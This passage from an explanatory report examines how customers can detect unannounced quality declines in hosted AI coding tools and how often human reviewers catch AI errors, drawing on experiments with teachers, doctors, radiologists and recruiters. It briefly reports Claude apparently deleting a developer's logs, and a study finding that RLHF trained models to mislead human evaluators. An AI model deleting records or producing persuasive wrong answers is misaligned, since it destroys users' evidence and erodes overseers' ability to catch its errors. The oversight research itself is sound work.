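Next, a customer can log the date, model name, harness version, effort setting, standing instructions, input and result for each output. It also helps to log which model actually did the work, since InfoQ reports complaints that Claude Code hands some subtasks to a cheaper model, Haiku, and shows this only in its most detailed logs. The customer can then compare the date of a decline with the provider's published changes, which Anthropic (2026) lists by date for Claude Code. The customer also has to preserve the logs. The developer behind the AMD analysis had lost most of January's logs, apparently because Claude deleted them, and so had no record of much of the period when the tool had worked well.

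Finally, a customer can keep a set of test tasks with known answers and rerun it regularly. This is the only one of the three measures that can reveal a change nobody announced, but small declines take a surprising number of tests to detect. Suppose a model completes 90% of tasks and a fault reduces that to 87%, a decline of about the size that Anthropic found in its broader tests. The customer wants an 80% chance of detecting the decline (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the 5% level). The standard formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of independent tests needed on each version:

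n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm rate and power. For a fall from 90% to 87%, n is about 1,800 tests per version, or 3,600 in all. A computer can mark most coding tasks, but a clinician who needed 4.5 minutes for each draft letter would need 270 hours. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take only about 200 tests per version, because n shrinks as the square of the difference grows. Rare errors can take many more tests to track. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of letters with a wrong dose would take about 2,300 letters from each version.

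Running the same tasks on both versions can reduce these numbers, because the customer needs to look only at tasks whose result changed. If 4 tasks in every 100 newly fail and 1 newly passes, about 430 tasks are enough to detect the fall from 90% to 87%. The reduction depends on the two versions mostly succeeding and failing on the same tasks, and it disappears if their results are unrelated. The customer also needs saved results from before the change, since the provider may no longer offer the old version.

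A public tracker run by MarginLab shows how hard this is. It tests Claude Code every day, and in January 2026 it showed a statistically significant fall of about 4% over a month, according to a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage. A co-author of SWE-bench, a well-known set of coding tests, objected that the tracker ran only 50 tasks, once a day, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. With 50 tasks, chance alone can easily move a daily score by 14 percentage points. Thariq, from the Claude Code team, replied that Anthropic had introduced a harness fault on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. The tracker would have made only about 100 to 150 runs in that time, too few to measure a small decline. Daily testing also increases the number of false alarms. At the 5% significance level, a customer can expect about 18 a year even if the service never changes.

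A customer whose tests never included an hour-long pause would have missed the deletion bug, no matter how many tests they ran. Even when the score clearly falls, the customer often can't repair the fault, but can switch models, add reviewers or complain to the provider.

### What an open-weight model would have changed

A company running an open-weight model on its own machines could have kept the old model, serving software and harness, and rerun failed tasks on both the old and new versions. It could also have identified which turns had no reasoning. It would have received an update like OpenAI's only when it chose to install one.

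But inspecting the weights would not have revealed the faults of 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) points out that the models were not to blame. A harness that deletes reasoning would do the same damage to an open-weight model, and customers who rent such a model through someone else's service can still face unannounced server changes. For these faults, access to the harness's code and a record of its changes would have been more useful than access to the model.

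An organization that runs its own model also has to find the faults itself. Anthropic had the weights, the source code, its own usage data and complaints from a very large number of users, and it still took until April to explain problems that users had begun reporting in March. A clinic or small software company would have far fewer reports and fewer engineers. The Claude Code case therefore supports a limited version of the claim that closed models hinder debugging. Customers could not confirm or repair the causes, and for weeks they could not rule out that the problem was their own, but the causes were hard to find even with full access.

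## How many AI errors do people catch?

To measure how often reviewers notice errors, researchers deliberately place known errors, called seeded errors, in the work and check how the reviewers handle them. In several of these experiments, people missed more than half of the errors, though one group of very experienced readers was not misled at all. It is harder to establish why people miss errors than to show that they do.

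### Teachers and a mark that was plainly wrong

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's answers to an exercise in the teacher's own subject, along with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out that four correct answers deserved an 8 and one correct answer deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told each teacher either that a colleague had suggested the 5 or that an AI grader had, then asked what mark the teacher thought was fair.

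The suggested mark was 3 points from the fair one. This is how far away the teachers' own marks were, on average:

| Error in the suggested mark | "From a colleague" | "From an AI grader" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected about half of the error when the mark was too harsh (54% when it was labelled as a colleague's and 47% when it was labelled as an AI's) and less than half when it was too lenient (36% and 40%). These percentages don't show how many teachers caught the error, because an average correction of 1.5 points could mean that every teacher moved the mark halfway, or that half of them corrected it fully and the rest left it alone. Some teachers may also have disagreed with the mark calculated from the checklist. Several commented that illness, learning difficulties or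 family circumstances affect how they grade.

The paper's headline figure is that the gap after a harsh mark was 22% larger under the AI label. This doesn't mean that teachers missed 22% more errors. The figure comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as age, education and subject, and estimates the label's effect at 0.30 points, which is 22% of 1.38. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. The label made no clear difference on lenient marks. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one on harsh marks, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

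Why would only harsh marks get this extra deference? After grading, the teachers rated whoever had supposedly suggested the mark. They rated the AI's ability below a colleague's, but by less when the mark was harsh. Goulas and colleagues think severity can look like competence, so a strict machine seems rigorous while a generous one seems to have made a mistake. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for 47%. (The two overlap, which is why they add up to more than 100%.)

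The explanation is tentative because teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, and that choice may have influenced the ratings. The paper is also inconsistent. It reports lower ability ratings for the AI in both cases, but its interpretation of the result for harsh marks assumes that the AI label raised them.

The label's effect on harsh marks was largest among humanities teachers (0.53 points), teachers confident with technology (0.49), those under 51 (0.46) and those with a postgraduate degree (0.44). It was close to zero among older teachers, those less confident with technology and science teachers, although some of these comparisons are too imprecise to show that the groups differ. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all, but Megalokonomou says in Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust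 AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026) that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

### Doctors and drafted replies

An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) was closer to everyday review. According to the summary in PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, edited the drafts as they saw fit, and "sent" them. Four drafts contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them as a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the dismissal of a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) as a stomach bug.

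Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. The average doctor missed two thirds of them, and only one doctor corrected all four. In a batch of 1,000 letters with 50 errors, reviewers who caught one third of the errors would miss about 33.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that treats edits as proof of careful review would count those doctors as careful.

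The detection rate is based on only 80 chances to catch an error, because 20 doctors each reviewed drafts containing four errors. The patients were fictitious, so a missed clot had no consequences. A good tool should also produce far fewer than four serious errors in 18 drafts, and doctors may read differently when errors are rarer.

The setting was unusual too, because doctors in ordinary practice can ignore the drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes similarly low use in other pilots and reports that clinicians needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it. Low use limits how many errors can reach patients, but it doesn't show how carefully doctors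 read the drafts they do use.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment of this type predates most of today's AI products. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers made up a suggested category for each image, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

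*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. Very experienced radiologists did best, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

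These falls are the difference between readings with right suggestions and readings with wrong ones, so they combine the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. Without unaided readings for comparison, it is impossible to tell how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked something that was not an aneurysm, such as a harmless variation in a blood vessel. The table shows how often readers rated those ten scans as unremarkable.

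| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI marking |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In this experiment, review worked at least for the most experienced readers. Without the AI, they were no better than the others at dismissing harmless findings, but its false markings did not change their overall rate. Each group had only three readers, so this could reflect three unusually independent people. The experiment also tested only false alarms, which give the reader a specific place to look. An aneurysm that the AI failed to mark would be more like an omission from a clinical note, because nothing would direct the reader to it.

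### Answers outside the reviewer's own knowledge

Teachers and radiologists were judging work in their own fields, but researchers who study scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) want to know what happens when the reviewer is not an expert. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It answered one question in four incorrectly.

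In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with a GPT-3.5 model, and then answered again. They could not look anything up. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the AI alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

The AI's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of them (37.5%). Random guessing would have given about 50%. The 37.5% figure also overstates how often people caught the error. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that the AI had switched to the correct answer by itself in 20 of them. In others, participants seemed to have selected the opposite of what they meant, or had learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about 21% of the 192 cases, people had exposed contradictions or reasoned their way to the right answer.

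Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both options. When the AI was wrong, they were right more often than the other participants. But their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, and the researchers had not planned the analysis that found the improvement.

In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of web research for each. Some also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%, so the list didn't help. Again, neither group did better than the AI alone, which got 75%. After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

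Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. People checking a long answer may find that several of its claims are true and become surer of its conclusion, even though the error lies elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, and it would apply to anyone reviewing a mostly accurate document. But web sources on these questions may also mislead everyone, including people who haven't seen the AI's answers. A comparison group of such people could test this, but the study had only ten. They averaged 73%, the same as the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Their two highest scores, about 90% and 88%, were above those of all 106, and their two lowest were 50% and 58%.

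In a more encouraging earlier study, from 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model outperformed both the people and the model working alone, and suggested that careful questioning of the model had contributed. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that conversations leading to correct answers on factual questions were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the participant compared with 5.6 for wrong answers. A repeat of the experiment showed a larger difference. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it should become less useful as models improve.

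The reanalysis weakens the case for cross-examination but isn't conclusive, because harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, whatever strategy people use. On a reading-comprehension task in the same study, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy.

### Code and long documents

Software companies often ask developers to take extra care with AI-written code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labelling code as AI-generated makes reviewers more careful. The researchers tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as each reviewed four short Python files containing planted faults. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones between participants.

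Reviewers looked longer at a passage when it carried the label, by up to 15 seconds (60%) on the more complex code. Many said afterwards that they had read it more thoroughly. Their eye movements didn't support this, because closer reading should have shortened the jumps between points on the screen, but the jumps were as long as before. Khojah and colleagues didn't count how many faults people found, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped. It may have, since an earlier study they cite found that developers who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs.

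The label also included the prompt that supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it. Some compared the code with the prompt line by line, as they would with a specification. Including the prompt takes almost no effort and gives reviewers something to check the code against, although this comparison won't reveal an error in the prompt itself.

Automated comments can draw a reviewer's attention to the wrong places. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers working with AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

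Good presentation may also mislead reviewers of long reports and dense arguments. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the material got denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features such as fluent writing and orderly structure, and accepted wrong answers that were well presented. They also confused separate criteria, such as whether an answer was correct and whether it was relevant. This evidence is largely interpretive and doesn't provide a detection rate, but it suggests that a reviewer can finish a long checklist without testing the claims.

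### Automation bias and other explanations

A reviewer may miss an error because of automation bias, or because they are rushed, lack the expertise, or have no reliable source to check the output against. An experiment must hold some of these causes constant to separate them.

| Experiment | What reviewers could check against | Comparison that isolates the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' marks | A checklist giving the answer | The same mark under a colleague's name |
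| Doctors' replies | The patient's message and their own training | None |
| Mammograms | The image | None without a suggestion |
| Aneurysm scans | The image | The same scans without AI |
| Questions with an AI chat | The AI's other statements | The person's own answer beforehand |
| Questions with web research | Web sources | Ten people who never saw the AI's answer |

The teacher experiment provides the clearest evidence of automation bias. Every teacher had the checklist, and random assignment made the groups similar in expertise, so only the label can explain the difference between them. The aneurysm experiment also isolates the AI's influence, and suggests that expertise protects against it. The mammogram results also suggest that expertise helps, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Neither imaging experiment could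 randomly assign experience, so the more and less experienced readers may have differed in other ways too.

Many explanations fit the doctors' results. Biro and colleagues mention automation bias, confirmation bias, burnout, workload, and the difficulty of thinking of another diagnosis after reading a plausible one. The experiment had no group that wrote its own replies or checked a colleague's, so we can't tell which of these explanations is right. A lack of reference material probably doesn't explain why doctors missed a misspelled drug name, but it could explain why they missed the outdated vaccine advice.

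None of these experiments randomly gave some reviewers less time than others, so they can't show how much rushing contributes to missed errors. But time and sources are not always enough. In the web research experiment, participants lacked expertise and did no better than the AI, even with about 20 minutes per question, access to the web and, in the second wave, a $15 bonus for most correct answers.

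The way researchers count automation bias can exaggerate it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with trainee doctors, recorded automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's incorrect one, though some trainees might have made the same mistake alone. People may also change their minds after seeing AI output for reasons other than deference. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees who changed a rating gave a fairly even mix of reasons. Sometimes the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

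Warning people that an AI makes mistakes has mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't. But noticing that a system makes errors is much easier than catching each one. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

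People also miss human errors, but only the teacher experiment compares the two directly. When a harsh mark came from a supposed colleague, teachers' final marks were still 1.38 points from the fair mark, 87% of the gap that remained when the harsh mark was labelled as AI. Most of the gap therefore had nothing to do with AI. It may come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, or from disagreement about what the work deserved. A registered follow-up by the same researchers, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), should help separate these explanations because some teachers will see no suggested mark.

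## Do better models make the remaining errors harder to catch?

The experiments on teachers, doctors and radiologists each fixed how often the AI was wrong, so they can't show what happens to reviewers as models improve. A better model makes fewer errors, but people may catch a smaller share of them, for three reasons. First, people tend to overlook rare things. The evidence for this is strong but comes mostly from other kinds of work. Second, when checking turns up fewer errors, reviewers have less reason to check carefully, though this argument is mostly theory. Third, the errors that remain may be the ones that look right, but the evidence on this is mixed.

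### People miss rare things

In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that readers of mammograms missed cancers when 1% of cases had one, but found the same cancers when half of the cases did. Rarity wasn't the only difference, because the readers saw the rare cancers in what they took to be their ordinary work and the common ones in an obvious laboratory test. But people presumably take more care over patients they believe are real, which should have led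 the readers to miss fewer of the rare cancers.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one. The shift was about 1.8 standard deviations, though the true shift is probably smaller, because larger studies tended to find smaller shifts. People's ability to tell targets from harmless objects did not reliably change, and professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which searchers looked at fewer objects in each image as targets became rarer.

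Older research on automation gives some support to the idea that reviewers miss a larger share of an AI model's errors when errors are rare. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more of a system's failures when it failed more often, though even then they caught fewer than people doing the task by hand. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern, called the prevalence effect, among people labelling images for AI systems. In one condition, where 10% of the images contained the target, the average person missed more than half of them. Combining more people's judgments raised the miss rate, because most of those judgments were wrong.

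None of these experiments varied the share of faulty drafts among AI-written letters or code, and there are reasons to expect a different result there. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right, but a clinician who approves a letter rarely finds out. A letter can also be wrong in many ways, while most search experiments have one or two well-defined targets. Reviewers of AI text probably do miss more errors as errors become rarer, but the jump from 7% to 30% is not a good estimate of the increase.

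### The cost of motivating a reviewer

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, because reviewers spend their effort on output that is almost always correct.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose careful checking costs the reviewer c per item in time and attention (a cost here, not coverage). The AI is wrong with probability p, and careful checking raises the chance of catching an error by Δ. If the employer pays a bonus B for each catch, checking earns the reviewer an extra B × p × Δ on average. That is worth the effort only if

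B ≥ c / (pΔ)

With c = $2 and Δ = 0.6, the bonus must be at least $33 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and $333 when it is wrong 1% of the time.

This looks alarming, but a bonus for catches doesn't actually cost the employer more as the AI improves. At a 1% error rate, a careful reviewer catches 6 errors in 1,000 items, and 6 bonuses of $333 come to $2 per item. At 10%, 60 bonuses of $33 also come to $2 per item. (This assumes that a careless reviewer catches nothing.)

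The paradox arises when the employer pays for correct final output. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general result for this kind of pay and treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who approves everything is already right 99% of the time, and careful checking raises this to 99.6%. The reward for a correct item must still be $333 to make the 0.6-point improvement worth $2 of effort, but the employer now pays it on 996 of every 1,000 items, for an average of about $332 per item.

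If the employer paid only for catches, it would have to know which drafts had been wrong. Otherwise, reviewers could earn bonuses by "correcting" good ones. A careful reviewer would also have to review about 167 items, on average, for each bonus. A fine of $333 for each missed error would create the same incentive at an average cost of $1.33 per item, but Yin and colleagues' model doesn't allow negative pay, and few employees would accept such fines.

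Under more elaborate rules, such as bonuses for overall accuracy, pay in their model must still grow without limit as errors disappear, though possibly much more slowly. For workers who don't mind risk, the minimum pay grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate, so it doubles between a 10% and a 1% error rate instead of rising tenfold. The proof requires one pay rule to work at every error rate, so an employer who knew the error rate and adjusted the rule might be able to pay less.

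According to Wharton, employers facing these costs may delay adopting better AI, accept its occasional failures without review, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Its summary also includes a more useful suggestion, which is to choose AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If a model were wrong 1% of the time and reviewers knew that all its errors fell in a particular tenth of its output, the error rate there would be 10% and the bonus would fall back to $33. But Wharton also notes that today's AI tools tend to fail unpredictably, so reviewers may not know which tenth to check.

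Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the work and paying reviewers a bonus for correcting them. The reward for checking then depends on how often the employer plants errors, not on how often the AI makes them. With errors planted in 5% of items, a bonus of $67 would be enough in the example above, however good the model became. The employer also knows the correct answer for each planted error in advance, so it can verify a reviewer's correction. Yin and colleagues tested the idea only in simulations, where they assumed how workers would respond to pay.

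Experiments with people suggest that planted targets help, within limits. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with a T, each followed by feedback, improved their detection of the real ones. But when there were two possible targets, detection improved mainly for the one the researchers had planted more often. A hospital that plants only wrong doses might train its clinicians to find those but do little to help them notice missing allergies. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

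The economic models also leave out most of what motivates professionals. A doctor or lawyer may check carefully out of pride, concern for a patient or client, or fear of losing a licence. In the search experiments, intrinsic motivation reduced the prevalence effect.

### Checking less because the AI is better

It can be reasonable for a reviewer to check less as the AI improves. Lijo works out how long a reviewer should spend to minimise total time, including time later spent on errors that escape review. In his example, an escaped error takes 600 minutes to deal with, a caught one takes 10 minutes to fix, and finding an error takes 5 minutes on average. In his model, checking takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

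While the error rate stays above the threshold, a better model saves a great deal of reviewing time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. If 5% of drafts are wrong, the best checking time is about 9 minutes per draft, which catches 83% of the errors. If 1% are wrong, it is about 50 seconds, which catches only 15%. In both cases the reviewer misses about 8.5 errors per 1,000 drafts. Accuracy improves only when the error rate falls below the threshold and the reviewer stops checking altogether. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumed detection curve and shifts somewhat under other curves.

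The answer also depends on whether the reviewer knows the error rate. If the true rate is 5% and the reviewer believes it is 0.5%, the reviewer checks nothing and all 50 errors per 1,000 go uncaught. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a worker divides limited effort between doing each project well and finishing more projects. A better AI improves the joint result when the worker judges its ability correctly. When the worker overrates it, a better AI makes the joint result worse over some range. When the worker underrates it, the joint result still improves, but more slowly.

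Lijo tested the effect of overtrust, but on AI reviewers rather than people. When he told them that 3% of drafts were wrong but the true figure was actually 30%, a wrong number got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he told them the true rate. People using a hosted service may find it hard to keep their estimate of the error rate accurate, because the provider can change the model without their knowledge.

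HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes the best-known experiment on people, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was about 75%, 85% or 99% accurate, and told those with an AI how good it was. Recruiters with the 85% AI worked faster and followed its advice more often than those with the 75% AI but performed worse, which Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel".

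Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws almost the opposite lesson from the same results. From his reading of the working paper, he calculates how often the recruiters made the right decision:

| AI assistance | AI alone | Recruiter with AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 75% | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 85% | 74.4% |

The two groups with AI differ by only one percentage point. Recruiters with the better AI would have scored about 85% if they had accepted every recommendation, so their problem was overruling it when it was right, not trusting it too much. To end up at 74.4%, they must have overturned at least about an eighth of its correct recommendations, and more if they also corrected some of its errors.

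Collins has other doubts. Dell'Acqua's main measure combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, and on that measure the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance. The descriptions of the two systems differed in wording as well as accuracy. The better one was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, the other as having performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that the effect on accuracy wouldn't replicate, but he is more optimistic about the effect on time and effort.

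Collins is right about the accuracy figures. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people put in less effort when they think an AI is better, but weak evidence that a better AI produces worse decisions. It also shows that the formula for escaped errors is incomplete, because it leaves out right answers that reviewers change to wrong ones. As models improve, reviewers have more chances to introduce errors and fewer to correct them. This matters less for clinical letters, where a reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, than for predictions about job candidates, where the recruiters were worse than the AI to begin with.

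### Errors that look right

Developers often train language models to produce the kinds of answers people prefer when they compare or rate them. If the raters overlook an error, the training rewards an answer that contains it. A model could therefore learn to write more convincing answers without becoming more accurate.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's errors harder to catch. People had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge answers from models before and after this training. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming problems. The models were small and are now old. Developers have since trained models heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, where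 a persuasive wrong answer earns no reward. The concern still applies to work that only people can judge, such as a legal argument or a letter to a patient.

Later experiments tested how people respond to a model's wrong answers, but not whether training makes those answers more persuasive. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims on which the AI was unsure. The kinds of help that raised accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong, so they produced no overall gain. Showing people the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict, worked better. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the hidden verdict was right, and did not fall when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

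*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The paper describes this as overreliance and says participants adopted wrong AI answers more often than not. But they were no less accurate on those questions than people who hadn't seen the answers, so the model may have erred on questions that people also find hard.

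Errors can become harder to catch even if nothing makes them more persuasive. Suppose an older model makes 50 errors in 1,000 letters. Thirty are obvious to a clinician, like the "one pump" dose, and 20 are invisible on the page, like a missing symptom. Clinicians catch 90% of the obvious errors and 15% of the invisible ones, or 30 of the 50 (60%). A better model makes only 10 errors, of which 2 are obvious and 8 are invisible. The same clinicians, working just as carefully, now catch 3 of the 10 (30%), because a smaller share of the errors are obvious. An organisation that sees its detection rate fall should look at which errors people are missing before it blames the reviewers.

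The example assumes that improving a model reduces easy-to-catch errors first, which isn't certain. If easy and hard errors fell at the same rate, the same clinicians would still catch 60% of the remaining errors.

### Fewer escaped errors despite worse review

The fall in detection from 60% to 30% is hypothetical, but it helps to show what would have to happen for a better model to leave an organisation worse off.

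| Model and review | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Detection rate | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Much better model | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| Much better model, no review | 10 | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| Slightly better model | 30 | 30% | 9 | 21 |

With the much better model, escaped errors fall from 20 to 7, although review is half as effective. Even without any review, only 10 would escape, so if the error rate really falls from 5% to 1%, inattention can't cancel the improvement on the same amount of work. The original baggage experiment shows the same pattern. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, which is 35 misses per 1,000 images, and 30% when only 1% of images did, which is 3 per 1,000.

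A smaller improvement is riskier. If the error rate falls only to 3% and detection still drops to 30%, 2.1% of outputs escape with an error, slightly more than the 2% before. For the same volume of work, a better model can let more errors escape only if its error rate is above that earlier 2%. An organisation that relaxes its checks because a new model scores somewhat higher on a benchmark could easily be in this position.

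Even where the error rate falls to 1%, the benefit can disappear if the organisation produces more. At 7 escapes per 1,000 outputs, it would be back to 20 escapes once volume reached about 2.9 times its original level. The remaining errors could also be more serious, which an error count would not show. At the original volume, total harm would return to its earlier level if each error did 2.9 times as much harm on average. If volume had doubled, errors would need to be only 43% more harmful.

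The better model also makes review seem less worthwhile. If clinicians kept spending 4.5 minutes on each draft, 1,000 drafts would still take 75 hours. That is 2.5 hours per error caught with the older model and 25 hours with the better one. That increase gives managers a reason to cut reviewers, whether or not the remaining errors are serious.

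## What happens when there are fewer reviewers for more output?

Suppose an organisation produces 1,200 outputs a day and each takes 6 minutes to review, for a total of 7,200 minutes. If each person can review for 300 minutes a day, the organisation needs 24 reviewers. With 12, it has to halve either the time they spend on each output or the share of outputs they read.

If 2% of the outputs are wrong, there are 24 errors a day. Reviewers who take the full 6 minutes and catch 60% of the errors will stop 14.4 on an average day and let 9.6 through. What 12 reviewers can do depends on how they use their time:

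| Reviewers and method | Errors caught per day | Errors escaped per day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 reviewers, 6 minutes on every output | 14.4 | 9.6 |
| 12 reviewers, 6 minutes on a random half | 7.2 | 16.8 |
| 12 reviewers, 6 minutes on the riskier half, which contains 80% of the errors | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 12 reviewers, 3 minutes on every output | 8.8 | 15.2 |
| The same, if 2 minutes of each check go on preparation | 4.9 | 19.1 |

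The last two rows use Lijo's detection curve, adjusted so that a 6-minute check catches 60% of errors. On that curve, reviewers find more errors in the first minutes of a check than in later ones, so checking everything for 3 minutes catches more than checking a random half for 6. This advantage shrinks if reviewers need time to prepare, for instance to open a patient's record or search a court database, and it is gone when preparation takes a little over a minute. With 2 minutes of preparation, a 6-minute check leaves 4 minutes for checking, while a 3-minute check leaves only 1.

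Of the options for 12 reviewers, reading the riskier half of the output works best, but the organisation has to know which half is riskier. A better model would also help. If reviewers read a random half, the model's error rate would have to fall from 2% to about 1.1% to bring escaped errors back down to 9.6 a day.

An organisation can halve the reviewing time per output without dismissing anyone. It can leave posts empty when people go, or keep all 24 reviewers while output doubles to 2,400 a day. If the 24 reviewers then read a random half, 1.4% of outputs go out with an uncaught error. That is the same share as after a cut to 12 reviewers, but with double the output it amounts to twice as many errors, 33.6 a day. The best evidence on review load comes from a company that had more reviewers than before but far more work for them.

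### A software company that doubled its output

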